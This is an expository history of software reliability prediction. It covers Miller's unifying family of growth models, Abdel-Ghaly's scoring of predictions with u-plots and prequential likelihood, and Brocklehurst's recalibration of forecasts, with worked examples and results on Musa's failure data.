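By the mid-1980s there were several growth models with unrelated-looking formulas. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, showed that most of them describe the same process. Each fault waits a random time before it causes its first failure, and that time has an exponential distribution with the fault's own rate. Programmers see the first failures of all the faults in order of arrival, and statisticians call values sorted in this way order statistics. If the faults have rates λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the expected number of failures by time t is

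M(t) = Σ (1 − e^(−λⱼt))

where the sum runs over all the faults. The growth models differ only in the pattern of rates:

| Growth model | Pattern of fault rates | Expected failures in unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | A fixed number of equal rates | Finite |
| Goel–Okumoto | A Poisson-distributed number of equal rates | Finite |
| Littlewood (1981) | A fixed number of rates from a gamma distribution | Finite |
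| Musa–Okumoto | Among the rarer faults, each rate roughly a constant fraction of the one before | Unlimited |
| Duane, with reliability growing | Numbers of faults follow an inverse power of the rate | Unlimited |

All the models in the table follow from one formula, in which the density of faults with rate λ is proportional to λ^(α−1)e^(−βλ). A positive α gives Littlewood's model, α = 0 gives Musa and Okumoto's, and α between −1 and 0 with β = 0 gives Duane's. If α and β both grow very large while their ratio stays fixed, the rates become equal and the result is Jelinski–Moranda or Goel–Okumoto. Littlewood and Verrall's model does not belong to this family because it assumes independent intervals between failures, which three or more faults with unequal rates cannot produce.

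These models assume that faults act independently. Miller reports that G. E. Migneault, in experiments at NASA, saw programs with two faults fail at a higher rate than the sum of the two faults' separate rates.

Miller also used the family to show that a single failure history cannot distinguish Jelinski and Moranda's model from Goel and Okumoto's. The two models differ only in that Goel and Okumoto's treats the number of faults as random, with a Poisson distribution. Once the number of failures in a test is known, both models give the same probabilities for when those failures happened. The only other evidence is the number of failures, and a single count is not enough to tell whether the number of faults was fixed or random. Telling the models apart would take debugging histories from many programs written to the same specification.

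Other pairs of models can be told apart in principle but hardly in practice. As α approaches zero, Littlewood's curve turns into Musa and Okumoto's, although only Littlewood's has a finite expected total of failures. Miller found "no sharp demarcation" between them over a limited period of testing. Chance variation can easily make the wrong model fit better than the true one.

The table shows how this affects predictions. It gives the results of fitting three Poisson processes by maximum likelihood to the ten invented intervals from the previous section, which total 181 hours.

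| Curve | Median time to the next failure (hours) | Expected failures in the next 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Goel–Okumoto | 24 | 5 |
| Musa–Okumoto | 22 | 14 |
| Duane | 16 | 34 |

The ten recorded intervals are only about 1.25 times as probable under the best-fitting curve, Musa and Okumoto's, as under the worst-fitting one, Duane's. No reasonable test could distinguish the two curves on that evidence, yet their forecasts for the next 1,000 hours differ by a factor of more than six. The forecasts of the next failure are closer together because they don't extend the curves nearly as far.

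In 1983 Farr had advised analysts to use the model that suited their data, since experts disagreed about which was best. Miller's results show that this is hard to do with a single history. Knowledge of fault sizes from other programs could help, but the evidence available in 1985 supported two different models. In the NASA experiments, rates fell by a roughly constant ratio from one fault to the next, which favours Musa and Okumoto's model. At IBM, R. W. Phillips had found that the number of faults of each size followed an inverse power of the rate, which leads to Duane's curve. Miller thought that further experiments might link particular types of software to particular patterns, so that an analyst could narrow the choice of models before testing began.

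## 1983 to 1986: scoring predictions against the next failure

Musa's System 1, usually called S1, failed 136 times. Abdel-Ghaly prints the intervals between its failures, in seconds of execution time, along with the Jelinski–Moranda estimates at several points in the record. After 100 failures, those estimates give six remaining faults and imply a mean time to the next failure of about 2,500 seconds. Fitting Duane's curve to the same 100 intervals gives about 800 seconds. The next ten intervals averaged roughly 700 seconds, and four were shorter than 150 seconds.

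In *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986) started from disagreements of this kind. They wanted to help users find out which predictions to trust for their own program, rather than to find the growth model that is best in general. Users would do this by comparing each prediction with the failure that followed it. Abdel-Ghaly's thesis credits earlier versions of this approach to Braun and Paine in 1977 and to Keiller, Littlewood and colleagues in 1983.

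### Why plausible assumptions and a good fit were not enough

Most earlier comparisons of growth models had examined the models' assumptions. But every model makes simplifying assumptions, and nobody can tell from these alone how much they will harm the forecasts. For example, it is unrealistic to assume that all faults are equal, but so is Littlewood and Verrall's assumption that failure rates are independent.

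Goodness of fit is no better a guide, because it measures how closely a curve follows the failures used to fit it. The curves fitted earlier to the ten invented intervals matched them almost equally well but gave very different forecasts.

Formal tests of fit must also account for the parameters being estimated from the data under test, and Abdel-Ghaly found even the simplest growth models too complicated for that calculation. The usual approximations assume that the amount of data can increase without limit, but a program with N faults and perfect repairs can fail at most N times.

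A fitted curve may reveal little about the process behind it. In a recent example, Huynh simulated failure histories from known curves and used a statistical procedure to estimate how often each curve switched between steepening and flattening. In one group of 200 histories, the procedure produced a single answer for only 22, and 11 of those were wrong.

### Prediction systems

Predicting failures requires a growth model, a method of estimating the model's parameters from past failures, and a rule for turning the estimates into probabilities for future failures. Abdel-Ghaly calls this combination a prediction system. A serious error in any of these can ruin the forecast. Littlewood and Sofer, for example, improved the Jelinski–Moranda model's predictions mainly by estimating its parameters differently.

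Abdel-Ghaly saw no practical way of testing the parts separately, so he scored the output of the whole system. As in real use, the analyst fits the growth model to the first few failures and predicts the next interval, then compares the prediction with the interval that occurred. The analyst adds that interval to the data, re-estimates the parameters and predicts the following interval, so each prediction uses only data from earlier failures.

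### The u-plot

A prediction system gives a probability F(t) that the next failure will come within t hours, for every t. F is called the predictive distribution. When the failure occurs, the analyst evaluates F at the observed time to failure. The result, u, is the probability the system had given to a failure by that time.

After the ten invented intervals, the Jelinski–Moranda model predicts an exponential distribution with a mean of 65 hours. If the program then fails after 20 hours,

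u = 1 − e^(−20/65) = 0.26

The predicted probability of a failure that early was 26 per cent, so this result is unremarkable. A single interval shows little about a distribution, and the true distribution changes with every repair. Converting each interval to a u puts all the predictions on one scale. If they are correct, a tenth of the u values should fall below 0.1, half below 0.5, and so on. Dawid, in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, adds that the values should be independent of each other. Correct predictions have both properties whatever the true distributions are, so the analyst can test for them without knowing those distributions.

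The table shows the results when the Jelinski–Moranda model predicts each invented interval from the fifth onwards, using only the intervals before it. In this example, the eleventh interval is 20 hours.

| Failure | Predicted mean (hours) | Actual interval (hours) | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 15 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 17 | 22 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 33 | 20 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 35 | 25 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 43 | 28 | 0.48 |
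| 10 | 50 | 35 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 65 | 20 | 0.26 |

To draw the u-plot, the analyst marks the u values along the horizontal axis and draws a curve that starts at zero and rises by one-seventh at each mark. For correct predictions, the curve should stay close to the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The largest vertical gap between the two is the Kolmogorov distance. Here it is 0.32, just to the left of 0.46, where the curve has a height of only 0.14 because a single value is smaller. With seven predictions, chance alone produces gaps of up to 0.48 in 95 per cent of cases, so a distance of 0.32 is no evidence of error. (The values bunch around 0.5 because the invented history is smoother than real failure data.)

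A curve above the diagonal means that the predictions are too optimistic. Suppose that 30 per cent of the u values are below 0.1. The prediction system gave each of those early failures a chance of less than 10 per cent, but they happened 30 per cent of the time, so the program is failing sooner than predicted. The curve is at 0.3 where the diagonal is at 0.1. A curve below the diagonal means that early failures are rarer than predicted and the predictions are too pessimistic.

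### Drift and the y-plot

The u-plot ignores the order of the predictions, so early pessimism and later optimism can cancel out. The seven predictions in the table show signs of a drift from pessimism to optimism, because the two largest u values come first and the smallest comes last.

The y-plot keeps the order. The analyst converts each u to

x = −ln(1 − u)

For an exponential prediction, x is the actual interval divided by the predicted mean, which for the eleventh failure is 20/65, or 0.31. The analyst adds up the x values in order and divides each running total by the final one. If the predictions are correct, the resulting values should rise roughly evenly from 0 to 1, and the Kolmogorov distance again measures their departure from a straight line. In the example, the first two of the seven predictions account for 47 per cent of the total, because the intervals were longer than predicted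 at first and shorter later.

A constant bias does not bend the y-plot, though the u-plot would detect it. If every predicted mean is twice what it should be, the x values are halved on average and their running totals still climb evenly. Neither plot is good at detecting errors that change direction quickly, and Abdel-Ghaly expected the y-plot to find only slow drifts.

### Prequential likelihood

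Unlike the two plots, prequential likelihood compares prediction systems directly. Philip Dawid, a statistician then at University College London, set out the general approach in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). "Prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential". Under one of Dawid's principles, a forecasting system's score may depend only on the forecasts it actually made and on what then happened.

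Let fᵢ be the density of the predictive distribution for interval i, and tᵢ the interval that occurred. The prequential likelihood of predictions i to n is the product

PL = fᵢ(tᵢ) × fᵢ₊₁(tᵢ₊₁) × … × fₙ(tₙ)

A prediction system gives each interval between failures a probability density based on the intervals before it. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these densities is the density the system gave to the whole series. To compare systems A and B, the analyst divides A's product by B's. The result, called the prequential likelihood ratio, grows when A gave higher densities than B to the intervals that occurred.

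In the example, the Jelinski–Moranda prediction, with a mean of 65 hours, gave the observed interval of 20 hours a density of 0.0113 per hour. A rival prediction with a mean of 36 hours would have given it 0.0159, which is 1.4 times as high. The rival's density is higher for any interval shorter than about 48 hours. If the program had run for 100 hours before failing, the rival's density would have been lower by a factor of 1.9. Ten successive ratios of 1.4 in the rival's favor would multiply to about 30.

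Prequential likelihood penalises both biased and erratic predictions. If a system's predictions are consistently too long or too short, or are right on average but swing wildly from one failure to the next, the actual intervals between failures keep falling where its predicted densities are low. Predictions can also be too steady. If a bad repair really makes the program much less reliable, a system whose forecasts hardly change will score lower than one whose forecasts adjust.

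An ordinary comparison of fit favours growth models with more parameters, because a more flexible curve can always get closer to the data. Dawid points out that prequential scoring avoids this problem, because each forecast is made without using the value that tests it. It also does not assume that any of the competing models is true.

When the Jelinski–Moranda model estimates that no faults remain, it assigns a density of zero to every possible time to the next failure. If the program then fails, the prequential likelihood becomes zero and stays there, however accurate the later predictions are. On System 3, this would have happened at the 26th failure.

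### How large a ratio counts as evidence

Abdel-Ghaly cites Dawid's result that if the ratio of A to B tends to infinity, the data discredit B in favour of A. Real failure histories are finite, so an analyst also needs to know how large a ratio can arise by chance. Jean Ville published a theorem in 1939 that answers this question.

Suppose B is the true predictor, meaning that each interval really comes from the distribution B announced. At the next failure, the ratio of A to B is multiplied by a(t)/b(t), where a and b are the two densities. The expected value of this factor is

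∫ [a(t)/b(t)] b(t) dt = ∫ a(t) dt = 1

If B is the true predictor, the ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one pound and makes only fair bets. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching k pounds. Fair bets cannot raise the gambler's expected total above one pound, so k times the probability of reaching k is at most 1. This means the probability that the ratio ever reaches k is at most 1/k.

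The word "ever" matters because analysts check the ratio after each failure and may stop whenever they like. An ordinary significance test repeated this way would eventually reject a true predictor far more often than its stated error rate, but Ville's bound already covers every check. A ratio of 20 corresponds to the customary 5 per cent level, as *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) explains for a similar problem in neuroscience. The bound is slightly too cautious because the ratio usually jumps past k instead of landing on it, but *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes it as "quite tight" in practice.

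A ratio can also fall after peaking. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, warn that treating the highest value so far as the current value exaggerates the evidence. A peak of 20 still justifies rejecting B at the 5 per cent level, but it does not mean that the data now favour A by 20 to 1.

Both A and B may be poor, so rejecting B does not show that A is right. The comparison also becomes weaker if the analyst tries many rivals and reports only the most successful. With nine rivals, the probability that at least one ever reaches a ratio of k against a true predictor can be as high as 9/k, so rejection at the 5 per cent level requires a ratio of 180.

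### The results on S1

Abdel-Ghaly used the first 35 failures of S1 as initial data and then predicted the remaining 101 one at a time with each of ten prediction systems. The table gives the results for six of these systems. With 101 predictions, a Kolmogorov distance above about 0.13 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The last column shows how many times higher the prequential likelihood of Littlewood's 1981 model was than that of each system after all 136 failures.

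| Prediction system | u-plot distance | y-plot distance | Factor in favour of Littlewood (1981) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | 0.190 | 0.120 | 7,300 |
| Littlewood and Sofer's version | 0.170 | 0.116 | 11,000 |
| Goel–Okumoto | 0.153 | 0.125 | 1,300 |
| Duane | 0.159 | 0.093 | 50 |
| Littlewood–Verrall | 0.144 | 0.110 | 33 |
| Littlewood (1981) | 0.081 | 0.064 | 1 |

The Jelinski–Moranda u-plot lies above the diagonal throughout, so its predictions were too optimistic. Its distance from the diagonal, 0.190, is significant at the 1 per cent level. The Littlewood–Verrall plot lies almost entirely below the diagonal, so its predictions were too pessimistic, and its distance of 0.144 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Abdel-Ghaly concluded that the truth probably lay between the two, and that a cautious user would choose Littlewood–Verrall to avoid overestimating the program's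 reliability.

The three systems that assume all faults are the same size had the lowest prequential likelihoods, as one would expect from the NASA experiments on fault size. Littlewood and Sofer's version was less biased than the original but had a slightly lower likelihood, so their estimation method did not fix the model's problems on S1.

The Jelinski–Moranda predictions clearly got substantially worse, but the y-plot test missed the change, as none of the y-plot distances is significant. Of the first 55 u values, 24 were above 0.5, close to the half that correct predictions would give, but only ten of the last 46 were. Correct predictions would produce ten or fewer less than once in 10,000 times. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because Abdel-Ghaly chose the dividing point after looking at the data.

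The Jelinski–Moranda predictions were also unsteady. The predicted median changed by almost 10 per cent on average from one failure to the next, compared with 3 per cent for Littlewood–Verrall. Those figures cannot show whether the program's reliability was really moving about so much. The prequential likelihood ratio can help, because it rewards changes in the forecast only if the intervals change too:

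| Failures so far | Ratio of Littlewood–Verrall to Jelinski–Moranda |
|---|---|
| 55 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 10 |
| 95 | 0.15 |
| 105 | 11 |
| 115 | 560 |
| 125 | 1,230 |
| 135 | 840 |

After 75 failures Littlewood–Verrall was ahead by 10 to 1, but 20 failures later it was behind by more than 6 to 1. The early lead is not reliable evidence, because under Ville's bound a true predictor can fall behind by a factor of 10 with a probability of up to 10 per cent. The later lead is far too large to explain by luck. It fell to about 220 to 1 at the last failure, which came after a long interval of 4,116 seconds and so favoured the more optimistic system.

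The case for Littlewood's 1981 model over Littlewood–Verrall is weaker. If Littlewood–Verrall were the true predictor, the chance that one of its nine rivals would reach a ratio of 33 at some point could be as high as 27 per cent. The main evidence against Littlewood–Verrall is its u-plot.

Abdel-Ghaly also converted the S1 record into failure counts for periods of 1,000 or 2,000 seconds and used versions of the growth models to predict the last 42 counts. He scored each model by squaring the difference between each actual and predicted count, dividing by the predicted count and adding up the results. Correct predictions should give a total of about 42. Littlewood–Verrall scored 36 and Littlewood's model 43, but Jelinski–Moranda scored 109, a total that correct predictions would almost never produce. Jelinski–Moranda therefore fails on S1 whether the record consists of intervals or counts.

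### Agreement on SS3

On S1, the disagreement between growth models was a warning that their predictions could be wrong. On SS3, another of Musa's systems, there was no such warning because seven of nine prediction systems produced similar forecasts, but all nine were badly wrong. The u-plot distance was 0.272 for Jelinski–Moranda and 0.238 for Littlewood–Verrall, both larger than any in the S1 table.

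Agreement between growth models is weak evidence that their predictions are accurate, because the models are not independent. Most belong to the single family that Miller described, and all are fitted to the same failure history. If that history violates an assumption they share, they can all be wrong. A user who fitted several models to SS3 and trusted them because they agreed would have been misled. Scoring each prediction against the next failure would have revealed the error.

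### Calibrated but uninformative

Dawid defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, in the long run, events given a 30 per cent probability happen 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The u-plot checks this for predictions of failure times. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

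Miller devised a prediction system in 1983 to make this point about software. It estimates the mean of the next interval between failures from only the last one or two intervals. Such a system can be calibrated because, if two successive intervals are exponentially distributed with the same mean, the chance that the second is more than r times as long as the first is 1/(1 + r), whatever that mean is. A forecaster who knows nothing about the program's reliability can therefore give the next interval an even chance of being longer than the last, and it will be longer half the time.

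Late in the S1 record, four successive intervals lasted 482, 5,509, 100 and 10 seconds. Miller's method, which uses only the previous interval, would have predicted medians of 482, 5,509 and 100 seconds for the last three. These forecasts are too erratic to plan around, yet Abdel-Ghaly reports a u-plot distance of 0.078 and a y-plot distance of 0.069 for the method on S1. Neither distance is statistically significant, and both are much better than those for Jelinski–Moranda and Littlewood–Verrall.

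Prequential likelihood immediately showed that the method predicted poorly. By the 135th failure, the likelihood for Littlewood–Verrall was 390 billion times that for the version that averages two intervals. Even Jelinski–Moranda, with its strong bias, had a likelihood more than a million times that of the two-interval version.

A stricter form of calibration would also have caught the flaw in Miller's method. Dawid considers forecasts that stay calibrated on every subset of occasions that a computable rule can pick out in advance, such as days that follow two days of rain. He shows that any two computable sets of forecasts that pass all such tests for the same events must eventually agree. Miller's method fails on an obvious subset, the forecasts made just after an unusually short or long interval. When a program usually runs for hundreds of seconds, forecasts made after a very short interval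 are far too pessimistic, and those made after a very long one are far too optimistic. The u-plot mixes the two groups, so their errors cancel.

Bias is often the less serious fault, because a user who knows the usual direction and size of an error can allow for it. The Littlewood–Verrall model's forecasts for S1 were consistently too pessimistic, but they followed the program's improvement. By 1984 Keiller and Littlewood had begun to correct new predictions this way.

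## 1987 to 1995: correcting predictions by their past errors

Keiller and Littlewood's recalibration method uses the u-plot of earlier predictions for a system to correct the next one by formula. Chan's 1986 doctoral thesis fixed a serious flaw in the method. Brocklehurst, Chan, Littlewood and Snell published the finished version in 1990 as *Recalibrating Software Reliability Models*. Brocklehurst then tested it on simulated and real failures in *Software Reliability Prediction* (1995).

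### The method step by step

Let F(t) be the probability that a prediction system gives to a failure within t hours, and H(t) the true probability. A function G connects them:

H(t) = G(F(t))

If the system is right, G(x) = x. If failures that it gives a 30 per cent chance happen half the time, G(0.3) = 0.5. The next u is below x exactly when the failure comes before the time that the system gave probability x, so G(x) is also the chance of a u below x. The u-plot of earlier predictions is therefore an estimate of G, provided that G has stayed roughly the same. This requires the system to keep making the same kind of error, but the program's reliability can change by any amount.

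At each failure, the analyst does the following:

1. Collect the u values of the system's earlier predictions and sort them.
2. Plot them as a u-plot and join the points with straight lines to get a continuous curve, the estimate of G.
3. Fit the growth model to all the failures so far and calculate F for the next interval.
4. Read G(F(t)) off the curve and use it as the probability of a failure within t hours.

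When the failure comes, the analyst works out its u from the uncorrected F, adds it to the collection and repeats the process.

Suppose a system has made nine predictions, with these u values in ascending order: 0.04, 0.05, 0.14, 0.19, 0.30, 0.33, 0.52, 0.61 and 0.83. Six of the nine failures came before the predicted median, so the system looks too optimistic. (Nine values are too few to rely on, but they keep the arithmetic short.) They divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten gaps, and each gap gets a tenth of the probability. G is therefore 0.1 at 0.04, 0.2 at 0.05, 0.5 at 0.30, and so on. If the next raw prediction is an exponential distribution with a mean of 65 hours, the correction changes it as follows:

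| | Raw prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the next failure | 45 hours | 23 hours |
| Chance of a failure within 20 hours | 26% | 47% |
| Time the program has a 10% chance of exceeding | 150 hours | 115 hours |

The correction reduces the median by half but the longest times by only a quarter, because the system's past errors were worse for short intervals than for long ones. The corrected distribution is no longer exponential and need not match any growth model. It is still based only on earlier failures, so the analyst can score it like any other prediction.

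### Jagged densities

When Chan and Littlewood scored the corrected predictions in 1986, the u-plots had improved but most of the prequential likelihoods had got worse. The likelihood depends on the density, which is the slope of the distribution. Correcting a prediction multiplies its density by the slope of G. Because G is made of straight pieces, its slope changes abruptly at every joint, and so does the corrected density.

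In the example, G rises by 0.1 between 0.30 and 0.33, a slope of 3.3. Over the next gap, from 0.33 to 0.52, the slope is 0.53. The corrected density is therefore more than six times as high at 25 hours as at 27. Such a sharp drop is implausible for a program, and it occurs because two past u values happened to be close together.

These accidents lower the likelihood on average, because the next u is more likely to land in a wide gap than in a narrow one, and wide gaps have low slopes. If the raw predictions are already perfect, the joined-up curve multiplies the density by a geometric mean of about 0.66 per failure over many failures. More data does not help, because the gaps shrink but stay just as uneven. After 62 failures, the likelihood of the corrected predictions would typically be about 100 billion times lower than that of the raw ones, although the probabilities themselves would have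 changed very little.

In one of Brocklehurst's simulated histories, all 62 corrected predictions were closer to the truth than the raw ones, in both median and distribution, yet the likelihood ratio ended at about 250,000 to 1 in favour of the raw predictions. Across all her simulations, the ratio favoured the joined-up correction in only 0.2 per cent of cases.

Chan fixed this by replacing the straight pieces with a cubic spline fitted to the u-plot by least squares. A cubic spline is a chain of cubic curves that meet without a jump in slope or curvature, so the corrected density is smooth. Most of the probabilities that users want hardly change, and prequential likelihood becomes a fair way to compare the corrected predictions with the raw ones.

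### Two thousand simulated predictions

The true distribution of real failures is unknown, so Brocklehurst simulated failure histories from known distributions. She generated 100 histories of 101 intervals from each of five growth models: Jelinski–Moranda, Duane, Littlewood's 1981 model, Littlewood–Verrall and a variant of it by Keiller and Littlewood. She then analysed each history with the four models that had not produced it, which gave 2,000 predictions of the 101st interval, and corrected each prediction with the joined-up curve.

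She judged the correction's success by whether it reduced the Kolmogorov distance between the predicted and true distributions, and by whether it brought the predicted median closer to the true median.

| When the analyst applies the correction | Share of cases | Distribution closer to the truth | Median closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 61% | 70% |
| Only if the u-plot is significant at the 5% level | 43% | 89% | 91% |
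| Only if the u-plot is significant at the 1% level | 27% | 92% | 94% |

These figures imply that when the u-plot was not significant, correction improved the distribution in only about 40 per cent of cases and the median in about 54 per cent. A nearly straight u-plot leaves little to correct, so correction makes little difference either way, and the roughness of the joined-up curve increases the Kolmogorov distance. Brocklehurst therefore recommended correcting predictions routinely.

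Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, give a formula for what correction can gain. They work with economic forecasts, but the mathematics is the same. If an analyst corrects with an estimate Ĝ when the true curve is G, the expected gain in the logarithm of the density is

D(G, diagonal) − D(G, Ĝ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. The first term is the system's miscalibration, and no correction can gain more than that. The second is the cost of estimating G badly. If the raw predictions are nearly calibrated, the cost can easily exceed the gain.

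The simulation favours recalibration in one respect. All five models describe programs whose reliability improves smoothly, so even a wrong model tends to err consistently. Brocklehurst also scored the predictions of the 40th to 101st intervals. For these, the joined-up correction improved most of a history's predicted distributions in only 38 per cent of cases, and most of its predicted medians in 61 per cent. Early in a history there are fewer u values from which to estimate G, and there was less bias to remove.

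### Errors in fitting the past

Littlewood and Keiller had also suggested a way to estimate G that takes less computation. In ordinary recalibration, the analyst refits the growth model after every failure. In their alternative, the analyst fits the model once, to all the data so far, and uses that fit to calculate a prediction for each earlier interval. Brocklehurst calls these predictions retrodictions.

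Correcting with retrodictions improved the distribution in 20 per cent of the simulated cases and the median in 44 per cent. In one history generated by Littlewood and Verrall's model, the Jelinski–Moranda predictions were too optimistic but the retrodictions were on average too pessimistic, so the correction made the predictions even more optimistic. In another history, generated by Duane's model, the predictions were far too optimistic but the retrodictions showed no bias, so the correction did almost nothing.

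A fitted curve passes through the middle of its data, so its positive and negative errors largely cancel. A prediction lies beyond the data, where a wrong curve tends to err in one direction. Only 5 per cent of the retrodictive u-plots were significant at the 5 per cent level, the proportion expected from perfect predictions, compared with 43 per cent for real predictions from the same models.

The same reasoning limits what ordinary recalibration can correct. Its u-plot records errors in predicting the next failure, which may differ from errors in predicting the twentieth failure from now. Correcting a twenty-step forecast requires a record of earlier twenty-step forecasts. If a program has failed 100 times and the analyst begins predicting after the 35th failure, there are 65 one-step predictions to learn from but only 46 twenty-step predictions, of which no more than three cover separate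 stretches of the history. Brocklehurst thought the problem might be impossible to overcome with data from a single program.

### Results on real failures

On Musa's System 1, the raw u-plot distances were 0.190 for Jelinski–Moranda and 0.144 for Littlewood–Verrall. After spline recalibration, the larger distance was 0.119 and the smaller was 0.089. Neither is significant at the 5 per cent level.

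SS3 was a harder test because all nine prediction systems had been badly wrong on it, so even the best of them would not have given a good forecast. Correction greatly improved the predictions. The likelihood ratio in favour of the corrected predictions passed e⁴⁰ for Littlewood–Verrall and e⁹⁰ for Jelinski–Moranda. Ratios this large build up from modest gains. A density that is 20 per cent higher at each of 200 failures gives a ratio of more than e³⁶. The nine systems' errors on SS3 were large but consistent, and recalibration was designed for errors of this kind.

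Brocklehurst's thesis adds seven data sets. Two came from systems whose identity is confidential, with 168 and 394 failures. The other five came from one workstation at City University in London, where the user logged every failure for four years from March 1985. She applied sixteen prediction systems to each data set. Eight used standard growth models, and eight were simpler methods that assume little about the shape of the curve. That makes 112 combinations of system and data set:

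| | Raw predictions | After spline recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| u-plot significant at the 5% level | 80% | 32% |
| u-plot significant at the 1% level | 73% | 16% |

The raw figures show that growth models used as published performed very poorly, and no model was reliably the best. Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto were among the best on one of the confidential systems and Littlewood–Verrall was among the worst, but the order was reversed on three of the workstation data sets.

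The improvement is large, but 80 of the 112 combinations come from the one workstation, and its four smaller data sets are subsets of the fifth, so the evidence is narrower than it appears. The failures in its log also include a user's mistakes and awkward features of the software, so some of the "faults" were not defects in a program. Even after correction, u-plots were significant at the 5 per cent and 1 per cent levels far more often than would be expected by chance.

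The simpler methods also did well. One of them finds the longest recent stretch of the history with no sign of growth and assumes a constant failure rate over it. This method requires no difficult fitting, but it was often about as accurate as the other simple methods. After recalibration, the best simple methods were as accurate as the best standard growth models on some data sets and slightly less accurate on others. If users intend to correct the predictions, the choice of growth model matters less than one would expect from the long debate over assumptions.

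### When the pattern of error changes

Most of the bias that remained after correction came from errors that had changed during the record. Typically, a growth model's predictions were accurate early on and became too optimistic later. Suppose the first 50 predictions were correct, but in the next 50, failures with a predicted chance of 10 per cent happened 30 per cent of the time. The u-plot of all 100 has a height of 0.2 at 0.1, so the correction raises a 10 per cent chance only to 20 per cent, which is half the increase needed.

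Jelinski–Moranda and Goel–Okumoto were especially prone to this. Their u-plots remained significant at the 1 per cent level on four of the seven data sets. The worst results came from the larger confidential system, whose failures arrived in clusters. Between about the 320th and 380th failures, its failure rate was roughly four times the rate just before and just after.

The y-plot was designed to detect this kind of drift. In the simulations, however, correction was no more successful when the y-plot looked steady, and on the real data the y-plots were poor predictors of whether bias would remain.

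Brocklehurst tried estimating G from only the most recent predictions, in windows of 20 to 50. With windows of 20 or 30, none of the u-plots on any of the seven data sets was significant. But the corrected predictions were noisier, because 20 values give a rough estimate of G that shifts with each failure. Where ordinary recalibration had already worked, windows slightly lowered the prequential likelihood, and smaller windows lowered it more. Windows were worth using only where ordinary recalibration had left a serious bias. Wright, working with failure counts, had instead given older predictions gradually less weight and found the same trade-off between bias and noise.

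Recalibration also cannot remove random swings from one forecast to the next. If the Jelinski–Moranda model predicts that no faults remain, it puts the chance of a failure at zero, and the corrected chance is also zero because G(0) is always zero.

### Letting the record choose

By this point an analyst could have dozens of prediction systems for one program, because each of several growth models could be used raw, corrected, or corrected with various windows. The best system often changed partway through a record. Brocklehurst automated the choice with what she called a meta-predictor. At each failure, it selects the system with the highest prequential likelihood over the last few predictions and uses it to make the next prediction.

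On the seven data sets, the meta-predictor was about as accurate as the best single system, but no better. This is useful because nobody knows which system will be best until the failure record is complete. The meta-predictor's u-plots never deviated significantly from the diagonal. Small windows made its forecasts noisier, but choosing a system by only the latest failure still worked surprisingly well on some data sets.

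A less abrupt alternative is to average the systems. Lu, Brocklehurst and colleagues gave each system a weight proportional to its recent likelihood:

weight of system r = PLᵣ / (PL₁ + PL₂ + … + PLₙ)

If two systems have a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 over the chosen window, their weights are 0.91 and 0.09. At such ratios, averaging is close to switching, which may be why the results were only slightly better. Lyu and Nikora tried simpler averages, such as weighting every system equally or giving less weight to the most optimistic and pessimistic ones. According to Brocklehurst, these did no better than weighting by recent likelihood.

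Combining raw predictions clearly beat the best single system only when every system was badly wrong, and even then it improved predictions less than recalibration did. If all the forecasts are too optimistic, any average of them will be too. Brocklehurst advised applying a small but varied set of growth models, recalibrating each, and then using the meta-predictor to choose among them.

### The same correction in machine learning

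Machine-learning researchers now use this algorithm widely. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon described it in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) for neural networks that predict a quantity with a range of uncertainty. They hold back some data, calculate the u values, fit a rising curve to them and use the curve to adjust every new forecast. The data need not arrive in order, so they can estimate the curve once from a large sample, whereas a software analyst has to build it up failure by failure. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2021) applies the same transformation to disease forecasts.

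Dheur and Ben Taieb point out in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (2024) that a curve built directly from past u values has no usable slope at its steps, so the corrected distribution has none either. Chan's spline had dealt with a similar problem earlier.

The main concern in forecasting over time is still that errors change. Wu and Griffin update the correction after every outcome. They run five versions of it at once, ranging from fixed to rapidly adapting, and weight them by recent performance, much as Brocklehurst's meta-predictor chose among windows. They also train a neural network to predict the error from the shape of the forecast, before the outcome is known. The network gave the largest gains in simulations where the error switched between patterns. On nine exchange rates and US inflation, correction generally made the u values more uniform, but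 it improved accuracy mainly where the original forecasts had been poorly calibrated.

Brocklehurst had wanted a better test than the y-plot for detecting when a system's errors change. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents PITMonitor, which checks the u values as they arrive and controls false alarms however often the analyst looks. It detects sudden changes much faster than ones that start small and spread. Its developers suggest recalibrating automatically after an alarm, using only the u values since the change.

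A correction based on all past predictions together can also miss errors that cancel out, and no window or alarm can fix this. Miller's forecaster, which relied on the last interval or two, had a nearly straight u-plot because its errors after short and long intervals cancelled out, so recalibration would leave its forecasts almost unchanged. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar fault in large neural networks trained to forecast many kinds of data. When one of them predicted peaks in air pollution, 27 per cent of the outcomes fell below a level that should have had only 10 per cent below it. Correcting this would require a separate G for forecasts of peaks, and enough past peaks to estimate it.

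## 1991 to 2019: how far ahead and how low a failure rate can be predicted

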